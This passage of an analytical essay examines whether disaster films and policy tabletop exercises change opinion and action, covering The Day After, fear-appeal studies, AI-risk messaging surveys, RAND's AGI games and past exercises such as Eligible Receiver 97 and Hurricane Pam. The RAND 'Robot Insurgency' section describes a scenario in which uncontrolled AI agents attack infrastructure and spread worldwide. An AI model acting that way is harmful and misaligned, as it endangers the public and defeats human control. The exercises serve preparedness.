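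The telephone hotlines received few calls. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) reports a random survey of parents on the night after the broadcast. The survey found that the film was not very upsetting overall, though older children were more upset than younger ones.

Opinions about policy didn't change either. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) used random national telephone surveys, taken before and after the film on the same evening, and found no change in Americans' views of armaments or nuclear war. The one surprise was that the film helped Reagan. The researchers called this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, meaning that people support their leader when danger seems close. George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the film, so he may have contributed to that gain.

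More than a dozen reports found that the film had no measurable effect on what people wanted the government to do about nuclear weapons, according to a review by the psychologist Susan Fiske, *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). The studies were carried out from minutes to months afterwards, so they could detect slower changes of opinion that a survey on the night would miss. Fiske also describes a 1972 study of an earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*. That film made viewers more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, but did not change their policy preferences.

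Viewers did report thinking about nuclear war more after the film, and were much less likely to say that they put it out of their minds. The effect faded after several weeks. Viewers also learned what the film showed them. In Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman's 1985 study, which Fiske reviewed before publication, they became more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies and their own chances of survival.

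Much of this effect came from the publicity around the film. Feldman and Sigelman found that people thought more about nuclear war if they had read newspaper articles about the film or discussed it. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found many of the changes in people who hadn't watched. A study that only compares viewers with non-viewers will therefore understate the effect of the whole event, but one that only compares November with December will overstate it by including the effects of other news.

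A film can also make people think about a danger more often without making them give it higher priority. Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the film and 232 afterwards. Watching it made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a main concern, but did not make them rate nuclear war as more important when they compared it with inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad.

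### Worry that came before the film

National polls from the period are consistent with this. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) collects 44 poll questions from 1980 to 1991 on whether a nuclear war was likely or inevitable. The average share of respondents who thought so peaked at about 40 per cent in 1982. It was slightly lower in 1983, despite *The Day After* and Carl Sagan's campaign about nuclear winter, and had fallen to 22.5 per cent by 1991. These averages are rough, because some questions asked about the next few years and others gave no time limit.

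People can worry more about a war without thinking it more likely, and there is better polling on worry. In 1983 pollsters asked Americans the same question three times. In June, 51 per cent said they worried "a lot" about nuclear war. The figure rose to 59 per cent by late September and was 60 per cent in December, after the film. Nearly all the increase came before the broadcast, and the obvious cause is the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner on 1 September.

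One result in the December poll does suggest that nuclear war had become more prominent in people's minds. Eighteen per cent named it as the country's most important problem, twice the average for the year, though 52 per cent named the economy. The film may not have caused the increase. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles on 23 November, three days after the broadcast, and that could also explain it.

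In 1987 ABC showed *Amerika*, a series with roughly the opposite politics, in which Soviet troops occupy the United States under a United Nations flag. Adams surveyed people before it aired and re-surveyed those who had watched it afterwards. EPPC (1987), a conservative think tank in Washington, published the figures in an opinion column.

| Programme and answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *The Day After*: worry "a lot" about nuclear war | 59% (September 1983) | 60% (December 1983) |
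| *Amerika*: the United Nations does a good job | 49% | 50% |
| *Amerika*: the country spends too much on the military | 45% | 42% |
| *Amerika*: Americans take their freedoms for granted | 80% | 78% |

### An audience that already agreed

One explanation for the lack of change is that *The Day After* had few people left to persuade. Fiske reports that 77 per cent of Americans already supported a freeze by both superpowers. If the film had won over one in ten of the remaining 23 per cent, support would have risen by about 2 points. Most studies would have missed a rise that small. With samples the size of those in Knoxville, a rise of less than about 10 points could easily be due to chance.

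This argument works for the freeze but not for the questions about defence spending and trust in the government's handling of war and peace. Opinion on those was less one-sided, and researchers still found no effect. Fiske thinks this is unsurprising, because people take their political views from their social groups, their values and the major events of their lives, and a film is more likely to strengthen an existing view than to replace it. Overpeck gives the example of two families that a television news programme followed. They agreed on the film's message, but the family that favoured a freeze thought it was a slap in the face for complacent people, and the family that favoured deterrence thought it was propaganda.

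Winning more support would probably not have helped the freeze campaign much. The Senate had defeated a freeze resolution shortly before the broadcast, although about three-quarters of the public favoured one. That support was weaker than it looked, because in 1982 about as many people doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to a freeze agreement. Few voters put the issue above jobs and prices, and senators could vote against a freeze at little risk. The campaign needed its existing supporters to care more and to act, so a film was right to raise the issue's salience, but salience would have had to stay high until an election, and it fell within weeks.

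Overpeck argues that the lack of lasting influence *The Day After* had on opinion is partly beside the point, because the film got people to take part in public life. More than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil in Lawrence. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the broadcast. Six months later, a high-school senior told the *New York Times* that the nuclear issue would be a major factor in their first vote, partly because of the film. But the nuclear freeze movement was already large. Hundreds of thousands of people had marched in New York in June 1982, seventeen months before the broadcast, and the film produced nothing on that scale.

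### How the reaction reached the White House

Some viewers called the White House or ABC. According to Overpeck, the White House received enough calls that its operators needed a day to count them. ABC reported about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers, and most were in favour of the film. Fiske, who judged the response against what campaigners had hoped for, reports no flood of calls or letters to the White House, Congress, the networks or the newspapers.

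The White House also decided in advance how to record the calls. The Reagan Library's *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)* (1983) include the form that operators used that night. Operators were to thank the caller, say that nothing was more important to the president than his work to prevent nuclear war, and ask whether Reagan was on the right track in trying to reduce the number of nuclear weapons. The form had spaces for callers who opposed nuclear war and supported the president's efforts, callers who were frightened by the film, and callers who opposed both nuclear war and the president. It had no space for what a caller wanted the government to do, so someone who admired Reagan but wanted a freeze did not fit any category. An official who read only the totals would have learned how popular the president was but very little about callers' views on nuclear policy.

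The expected public reaction seems to have affected officials more than the actual one. Before any viewer called, the administration had arranged for Shultz to speak and prepared a script for answering calls. Two days after the broadcast, Reagan said publicly that the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know" and that his policies were meant to prevent such a war. The public's reaction, or the fear of it, led to two of the four levels of official action, attention and a restated position.

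### Fear without anything to do

Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to change behaviour by frightening people. In the best-known account of how such messages work, which Kim Witte published in 1992, people first judge how serious the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If the danger seems slight, they ignore the message. If it seems grave, they consider whether anything would reduce it and whether they could do it themselves. The belief that something would work and that they could do it is called efficacy. People who have this belief act against the danger, while those who lack it try to get rid of the fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

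A small experiment from 1965 shows that practical instructions can matter. Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The frightening booklets made students more likely to say they would get vaccinated, but no more likely to do it. Some booklets also had a campus map marking the health centre and listed the times students could go. About 28 per cent of the students who received those instructions got the injection, compared with 3 per cent of those without them.

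In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers on such experiments, covering more than 27,000 people. On average, a frightening message shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, so about 61 of every 100 people who received one scored above the comparison group's average. The messages worked better when they included something people could do. A stricter 2013 review by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok included only experiments that varied both the threat and efficacy (people's belief that they could act effectively against it) and then measured behaviour. In those experiments, the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

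The reviews reach different conclusions about what a threat does on its own. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that it had a smaller effect but did not backfire, which counts against the claim that frightening people makes them turn away. Most of the experiments concerned health, where one person can remove much of a danger with one decision. No individual can prevent a nuclear war, so efficacy has to mean believing that many people acting together could change what a government does.

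Surveys from the 1980s suggest that this political kind of efficacy matters. Fiske found that most Americans expected to die in a nuclear war and did nothing about it. The few who campaigned thought about the subject often, and believed that citizens could prevent a war even though they did not expect to survive one. People who built shelters and stored food thought a war could not be prevented but could be survived. Powell describes a study of high-school seniors by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman, which separated frequent worry about nuclear war from despair, the belief that humanity would probably not survive. Students who worried often were more interested in politics than others, while those who despaired were less interested. These findings don't prove that efficacy causes action, because joining a campaign may convince people that campaigns work.

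*The Day After* gave its viewers nothing to do. A group called the 800-NUCLEAR Project planned to advertise a free telephone number during the film and send callers a kit with advice on writing to Congress and joining local freeze groups. ABC refused to show the advertisement during the broadcast or for 48 hours afterwards, by which time some of the viewers' interest had passed. People did later ring an antinuclear number given on television, mostly to ask for information. Sagan's article on nuclear winter in *Parade* included a box headed "Something you can do", which suggested writing to Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Powell finds this remedy strikingly small beside the danger, and readers might have agreed, having just learned that neither a shelter nor a flight to New Zealand would help.

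The results only partly fit the theory. Schofield and Pavelchak found that after the film, people felt less able to help prevent a war and their feelings about it were more passive. By Witte's account, they should then have avoided the subject. But they became more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, and the increase was greatest among those who had watched. Fiske's review, published three years earlier and drawing on Schofield and Pavelchak's first reports, found no change in how able people felt to help prevent a war, so that drop is uncertain. It may be that fear, as with the tetanus booklets, was enough to make people intend to act but not enough to make them do something such as write a letter.

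### *The Day After Tomorrow*

The 2004 film *The Day After Tomorrow* also tested whether a catastrophe without a remedy can move people. In it, global warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on an ice age within days, far faster than any climate scientist thinks possible. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed a national sample of 529 American adults after its release. Viewers were more worried about global warming than non-viewers, gave it a higher priority as a national issue, and said they were more willing to take personal and political action. Their voting preferences also seemed to shift.

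This is a better result for a film than any in the studies of *The Day After*, possibly for two reasons. Americans had thought much less about climate change in 2004 than about nuclear war in 1983, so a film could add more. Viewers had also chosen to buy a cinema ticket, and people who were already concerned may have been more likely to go. Leiserowitz used statistical controls for differences such as political views, but they can't fully rule this out. The survey measured concern, policy priorities and intentions, but not whether anybody acted. Only about a tenth of American adults saw the film, and Leiserowitz found no sign that it had changed public opinion in the country as a whole.

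A British study by Thomas Lowe and colleagues, published in 2006, found similarly mixed effects. Viewers came out more concerned and wanted to act, but did not know how. The film also made some of them think extreme weather caused by climate change was less likely, perhaps because the events on screen were so hard to believe. An exaggerated disaster can apparently raise concern about a subject while weakening belief in the actual danger.

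### Warnings about AI

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a common criticism of AI catastrophe scenarios, that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, people who read the catastrophe headlines became more afraid of a catastrophe but remained much more concerned about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses.

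The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, that people who worry about extinction stop worrying about bias. But they measured concern, and critics can reply that the problem is policymakers' limited time. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and time spent on one danger is not available for the other. The experiments also used headlines, which are much weaker than a two-hour film or a long scenario with characters and dates.

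*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Respondents saw short messages about AI and were asked which would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and for each one picked the most and the least compelling of four messages chosen at random. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall and did badly in every group, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth out of the six themes.

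This method gives a reliable order of preference, but one of the 18 messages would have come first even if none of them would have persuaded anyone to sign a petition. Nobody in the study had the chance to sign anything, so the results show which messages people say are more persuasive, but not how many people any of them would persuade.

The researchers also have a stake in the subject. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to get the public engaged with AI risks. Their paper argues for a campaign strategy as well as presenting research. They take extinction seriously, so they were not trying to discredit the extinction message, which came last. They suggest that it failed because people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and can't relate an AI takeover to their own lives. They apply the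 point about growth to *AI 2027*, which they say got media attention without leading to public action. But the message test did not examine any of these causes, and people may have rejected the extinction messages simply because they thought extinction unlikely.

The paper also cites *The Day After* as a film that mobilised the public, but the studies of its viewers do not support that.

Surveys from 2025 show a gap, much like the one in December 1983, between people's concern about a danger and the priority they give it. In several polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60 per cent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. But when the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, unemployment and mental health. AI has advanced quickly since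 then, so the ranking may have changed.

Internet searches are somewhat closer to action than poll answers, because people make them unprompted. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, and rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on young people who had died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. The reported deaths fit Birkland's idea of a focusing event better than they fit a scenario, because the victims were real and identifiable and the public heard about them suddenly. The timing alone can't prove that the stories caused the searches, and looking something up is still a much weaker form of action than writing to a legislator.

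Even the most popular theme in the message test, job loss, may not lead people to political action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A worker who responds to a warning by signing up for a course puts no pressure on the government. To find out whether a film about AI could create that pressure, researchers would need to show it to people chosen at random, ask half of them to do something specific, such as call their senator about a named bill, and then count the calls.

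## Designing and running an exercise

Players in an exercise have to decide something before it ends, unlike viewers of a film, who can go home worried and do nothing. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, business leaders and academics, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these exercises in enough detail to follow its design step by step. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

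The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. They face a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. A week later in the scenario, they learn that AI agents (programs that act on their own) carried out the attack and that nobody controls the agents.

### The question

Before choosing the players or writing the script, an organiser has to decide what the exercise is meant to find out. Smith and colleagues wanted to know what judgements players would struggle to make, what capabilities they would wish they had, and what plans they would want to find already written. Rich Girven, who works on the series at RAND, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", and the answer to each of these questions points to something a government could do before a crisis.

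A question such as "Are we ready?" is much less useful, because any country will fail a hard enough scenario. One sign of a bad question is that the organisers could have written the after-action report before the players arrived. This report records what an exercise showed and what should be done about it.

Some exercises exist mainly to teach. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and technology companies racing to build extremely powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games run between September 2020 and July 2024, which averaged about four and a half hours each. The games were meant both to explore plausible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The aim of raising awareness makes what the games suggest about the future less trustworthy, because organisers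 who want players to leave worried have a reason to prefer rules that produce worrying outcomes.

### The players

Robot Insurgency is a two-hour exercise for 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. This makes it easier to recruit busy officials and to repeat the exercise with different people. RAND first invited officials whose current or most recent office dealt with AI, then people from other agencies that AI might affect. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four sessions, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

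Officials know what their departments can do in an emergency, while analysts may know more about the technology. With too few of either, players will spend the session guessing about legal powers or about what AI can do. The mix varied widely across the RAND sessions. All 11 players in the fourth were current or former officials, but the third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues don't separate the findings by type of player, so a reader can't tell whether officials and analysts worried about different things.

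Players may also have a financial interest in what an exercise recommends. In April 2026 the US Army held its second AI tabletop exercise with leaders of technology and security companies, including OpenAI, Google and CrowdStrike. The Army wanted their advice on where to invest in automated cyber defences, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). These leaders understand such defences better than most officers do, but some of their companies sell them. An organiser can include such players and have someone else write the recommendations.

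In at least 25 of the 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The facilitators found most groups by word of mouth, and held five games at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Such players make realistic moves, but their choices are weak evidence of how a minister who has never thought about AI would behave.

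### The roles

RAND asks for what it calls light roleplay. A player acting as treasury secretary represents the Treasury's interests but doesn't have to imitate any real secretary. The facilitator plays the national security adviser, who chairs the meeting, and so can move the discussion along while staying in character.

Nobody played China or the AI agents. In all four sessions, players wanted China's help against the agents and suggested that Washington set up a private channel to Beijing in advance. Nobody at the table could turn down a request for help or ask what the United States would offer in return. If a plan depends on another country's cooperation, someone should play that country.

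*Intelligence Rising* has four teams, two playing governments and two playing companies. Teams often spy on each other and sign agreements that they secretly break. But players don't always portray their roles well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other after an election in the game.

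They also report that China usually acted more consistently than the United States to reduce the danger. Thirty-four of the 43 games took place in Britain, elsewhere in Europe or in the United States, and none in China, though eight were fully remote. So the result probably reflects how Western players imagine Chinese leaders.

### Injects and turns

An inject is a piece of news or intelligence that the organisers give players during an exercise. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, an expert briefs the committee on attacks on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the government can't tell who is responsible. In the second turn, the players get confirmation that AI agents carried out the attacks. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread through computer systems around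 the world and begun to take over factories.

Withholding the attacker's identity in the first turn produced the most useful discussion. The response that players favoured depended on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also discourage a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
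- If an AI agent was acting alone, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks.

A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so players wanted a faster way to trace an attack. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They would have had little reason to do so if the organisers had named an attacker at the start.

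A second turn tests whether the first decision holds up when the facts change. It is most useful when it removes something players relied on. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the first turn, criminals exploit a fictional AI model whose developer has government backing, so ministers can put pressure on the developer. The second turn adds an equally capable model with open weights, which anyone can download and run, so the ministers lose that leverage.

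A poor second turn makes players feel responsible for something they couldn't have prevented, like the jump from 20 to 2,000 smallpox cases in Dark Winter. Robot Insurgency has a milder version of this problem. The agents spread no matter what the committee decides, so the exercise can't show whether any decision in the first turn would have contained them.

Organisers need rules that link decisions to results. In the exercise *Intelligence Rising*, each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among technologies, and it can keep either choice secret. The facilitator then works out the results of all the teams' choices at once. When a team deploys the most powerful kind of AI, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

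Such rules can produce the findings by themselves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. They report that governments failed to keep up in most games. That result reflects the designers' assumptions as well as the players' choices, so it is weak evidence about real governments.

Another result is harder to attribute to the rules. In almost all the games, when a team was about to deploy its most powerful AI, the facilitator explicitly offered the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team took it, though many players were well aware of the risks. But teams often reached this stage on the final turn, when waiting would have meant not deploying at all. Adding a turn after the expected ending would show whether this mattered.

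### Freedom to break the script

Players who can do only what the organisers expect will reveal little that the organisers don't already know. In the summer of 2002, the US military ran Millennium Challenge, a war game that cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people, to test new ideas about fighting with fast, closely networked forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded the enemy. He later told the Washington Post that his side had looked for the Americans' weakness "and put our strength against it". He attacked first and sank 16 American ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

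The organisers put the ships back and continued. They then restricted what Van Riper's forces could do. He gave up command of the enemy side and called the exercise "rigged".

The organisers had a reasonable case for restarting. Thousands of troops had been assembled for a limited time, and General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that reviving the defeated side gave the military many more days of experiment. But a victory under the new restrictions could not show that the ideas being tested would work against an opponent free to choose its own moves. The command that ran the exercise acknowledged in its final report that the restrictions had eventually made the outcome scripted.

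Van Riper set out his objections in a 20-page report to his superiors. A researcher requested the report in 2013, and the Defense Department released part of it eleven years later. Organisers who need to restart a game can avoid much of this trouble by recording the first result as a finding, along with the losing side's explanation of it.

Organisers of a discussion exercise are less likely to face an unwelcome defeat, because the next inject arrives whatever the players decide. In *Intelligence Rising*, players invent their own actions and the facilitator, usually with little time to think, decides whether they succeed. This allows surprises, but the outcome depends partly on the facilitator's opinions. Some organisers have a separate group of referees, known as a white cell, judge the actions instead.

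### Taking notes

In every RAND session, a dedicated notetaker records the issues, capabilities and plans that players mention, as well as needs that the discussion implies but nobody states. Analysts who watched the session then review the notes. Recording implied needs can catch something important, but it also lets analysts add their own conclusions. For example, when players asked which machines the government could shut down, the analysts inferred that the government needed better ways to coordinate with private companies. The inference is sensible, but readers should be able to tell it apart from what players said.

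*Observation Report*, a simple form from the American military exercise Eligible Receiver 97, has separate spaces for the observation, discussion, lesson learned and recommended action. An officer filling it in has to state what happened before saying what to do about it.

Without notes, organisers rely on memory, which favours dramatic games over dull ones. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* completed record forms for only 17 of their 43 games. To reduce the problem, the three senior facilitators each listed lessons separately, and a colleague who had not run the games then led them in grouping the answers. But the three had also helped design the game, compared experiences for years and co-written the paper, as they acknowledge. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among outside observers would be.

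### The after-action report

A good after-action report shows how widely the players shared each concern. Smith and colleagues do this for many of the requests in Robot Insurgency by giving the number of sessions, out of four, in which each came up.

| What players wanted | Sessions that raised it |
|---|---|
| A way to shut down selected machines and networks, working with the companies that make and run them | 4 |
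| Faster analysis of AI-enabled attacks, to find out who was responsible | 4 |
| A way to counterattack against the AI agents | 4 |
| Backup systems for vital infrastructure | 4 |
| A private channel to China, set up beforehand | 4 |
| A plan for what to tell the public | 2 |
| Communications that the agents could not compromise | 1 |

These counts don't rank the requests by importance. Players in all four sessions wanted to coordinate with companies and foreign governments, but only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the networks this would require. Without secure communications, several of the other requests would be of little use. The two groups that discussed the public disagreed about what to ask of it. Some players thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

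Four sessions are also too few to show that a concern is nearly universal. If 60 per cent of all possible groups would raise a topic, there is about a 13 per cent chance that all four groups will raise it. With ten groups, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. RAND ran ten sessions of it, with 119 participants. But more sessions don't correct a bias in the script, since every group plays from the same one.

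The report should also state the exercise's limits. Smith and colleagues disclose that they slightly changed the scenario between sessions. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Examining Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity and Resilience*, a report on an exercise about cyberattacks by foreign states, identifies questions that the exercise was not designed to answer.

RAND may give some future groups the ability to trace the attack quickly, which could provide better evidence about the players' requests. Comparing groups with and without this ability would show whether players use the time better or disagree about something else instead.

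### Testing real systems

Players in Robot Insurgency said that the government would have trouble shutting down compromised machines, but nobody tried to shut one down. Eligible Receiver 97, which the US military ran from 9 to 13 June 1997, included a real test. *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing, says that the attack on civilian power and telephone systems was simulated, based on an assessment of their weaknesses. In the real attack, on military networks, an NSA team entered many Defense Department computer systems using only commonly available tools.

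Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, quotes one of the attackers, who said they had the defenders "on the run" by the third day and had used only about 30 per cent of what they could have. Sceptical officials could still question the assessment behind the simulated blackout, but they could not deny that the attackers had got into the military's computers.

The exercise also showed officials how poorly they were organised. They made decisions too slowly to keep up with the attacks, could detect little, and had great difficulty working out who was behind them. A Marine Corps general noted that it was hard to tell a crime from a military attack, and so to know whether the police or the armed forces should respond. *JTF-GNO History*, an official account of the task force that followed, concludes that nobody was in charge of defending the department's networks.

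Officials learned of the results quickly. *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a set of briefing slides, lists a session for senior commanders on 25 June and one for the defence secretary on 3 July. But in February 1998, when two 16-year-old boys in California broke into military computers, again nobody took charge. The United States was then preparing for possible operations in the Gulf, and before the boys were identified, officials considered whether the intrusions were part of a coordinated strategic attack.

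On 23 July 1998 the Joint Chiefs ordered the creation of a joint task force to defend the networks, and it began work on 30 December. The exercise probably identified the problem and the intrusions made it urgent. The order came thirteen months after the exercise but only five months after the intrusions. The task force's first commander, Major General John Campbell, said in Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999) that the unit grew out of the exercise and that the intrusions reinforced the lesson. Martelle writes that the exercise led directly to what later became US Cyber Command, but that gives too little weight to the intrusions.

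Neither event determined the new organisation's form. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) reports that senior operations officers recommended expanding an existing centre in Texas, but the Joint Chiefs chose a new task force near Washington. The Navy objected to a draft charter that gave both top posts to the Air Force.

Unlike a discussion, a test of real systems can cause accidental damage, and its results may be too sensitive to publish. Two members of the NSA team campaigned for years to have the Eligible Receiver documents declassified, but more than twenty years after the exercise the government had released only part of them. In E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years*, the cyber policy researcher Herb Lin credited the exercise with reaching people who would not otherwise have paid attention. But while the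 results were secret, they could do little to persuade voters or most members of Congress.

### What an exercise can and cannot establish

Exercises are good at exposing gaps, confusion and missing authority, because one clear example can be enough to show that a problem exists. In the European sessions, officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because no government had agreed on a threshold beforehand. The same debate could delay the response to many real incidents. Organisers should still check each supposed gap afterwards, because a player who says that no law permits a shutdown may not know the law.

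An exercise cannot establish how likely the crisis is, because the organisers decided that it would happen. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* report that running the games made them much more concerned about military conflict over AI. They may have noticed a motive for war that they had overlooked, which would be a good reason to worry more. The number of games that ended in war is not a good reason, because their own rules and dice helped produce those wars.

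An exercise also cannot show what real leaders would do, because players have no voters to face and their wrong decisions harm nobody. Even players with the same information can give widely different advice. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions about a $200 billion Chinese programme to build AGI within a year. In the second turn, an American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

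Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. The sessions show which beliefs lead to which advice, and this helps in deciding what to research, but they can't be used to predict what a future president's advisers will believe.

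### AI companies' private exercises

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen to their companies if a disaster set off a public and political revolt. The executives thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI told Axios that its teams discuss a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

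The planners assumed that Democrats would gain strength in the midterm elections. They expected the party to move quickly to shut AI down after such an event. They thought this would be difficult because Congress might not understand the technology, much of the economy depended on building data centres, and people could already download open-weight models.

According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives saw no chance of regulation passing at the time, but wanted to shape the laws that leaders would turn to after a catastrophe. In Kingdon's terms, they were preparing proposals for a policy window they expected a disaster to open. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. Their forecast may be well informed, but it can't have come from the exercises.

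The assumption that a shutdown would be impractical may be correct, but it suits the companies. An executive imagining an angry legislator may invent one who is easy to persuade. The companies could test this by asking congressional staff or their own critics to play the legislators. Curi does not identify the players or describe the injects, and outsiders cannot check private exercises. If a private exercise revealed that a company could not stop its own runaway system, the government would need to know before a disaster happened.

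## From the exercise report to action taken

After an exercise exposes a weakness, somebody has to pay for the repair, do the work and keep at it when other problems seem more urgent. Official investigators have traced this stage in detail in Louisiana and Britain. In July 2004, Louisiana officials planned for a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. Britain rehearsed for epidemics repeatedly between 2003 and 2018 and was still badly prepared when Covid arrived. In both places, the exercises had identified many of the right problems.

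### Hurricane Pam

In September 1998 Hurricane Georges headed for Louisiana but turned away at the last moment. Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, behind levees (embankments) that would trap floodwater in the city, and about 100,000 people there had no transport of their own. According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's report on Katrina, planners met in the autumn of 1999 to work out what Georges would have done if it had kept going. They realised that a slow storm of only Category 3, the middle of the five-step scale, would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

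On 14 August 2000 Louisiana asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for a plan, and FEMA did not respond. A new FEMA director visited in 2001 and was surprised that no federal plan existed. That autumn the agency paid a contractor $97,000 to gather information, but after the 11 September attacks it moved staff to homeland security. Sean Fontenot, Louisiana's former chief planner, recalled that FEMA announced in January 2002 that there would be no more money (hearing record, Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, 2006). An attempt to revive the project in December 2002 also failed.

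In November 2003 the planners briefed General John Gordon, a White House adviser. Fontenot said Gordon was astonished that the plan still didn't exist. Money arrived in March 2004, nearly five years after the first meeting, and Louisiana had to spend it by the end of September. August and September are the worst months for hurricanes in the Gulf, so the exercise had to take place by July. That left the organisers about six weeks for preparations that Fontenot said would normally take six months to a year.

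Planners usually write a plan and then test it. The Pam team had no time for that, so officials would work through the storm's consequences topic by topic and write the plan as they went.

FEMA thought the first proposal, which covered 14 topics, cost too much, so Louisiana cut six, including evacuation before the storm arrived. Witnesses told the Senate that existing plans and studies already covered evacuation, while hardly anyone had planned for the aftermath. Spending a small budget on the aftermath was therefore reasonable, but the city's plan promised transport for people without vehicles, and leaving out evacuation removed a chance to find out whether the city could provide it. The exercise may still have covered some evacuation planning, since Madhu Beriwal, whose company IEM ran it, testified that three of the eight days dealt with the period before landfall.

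More than 300 people from 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies and 13 parishes (Louisiana's counties) took part from 16 to 23 July 2004. The National Weather Service designed a storm scenario in which water came over the levees and flooded the city to a depth of 10 to 20 feet. The organisers checked their damage estimates with parish officials beforehand so that players wouldn't spend the week disputing them. The Senate chapter gives the predicted deaths as 67,000, while Beriwal's *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006) gives 61,290, a figure that assumed only 36 per cent of people would leave in time.

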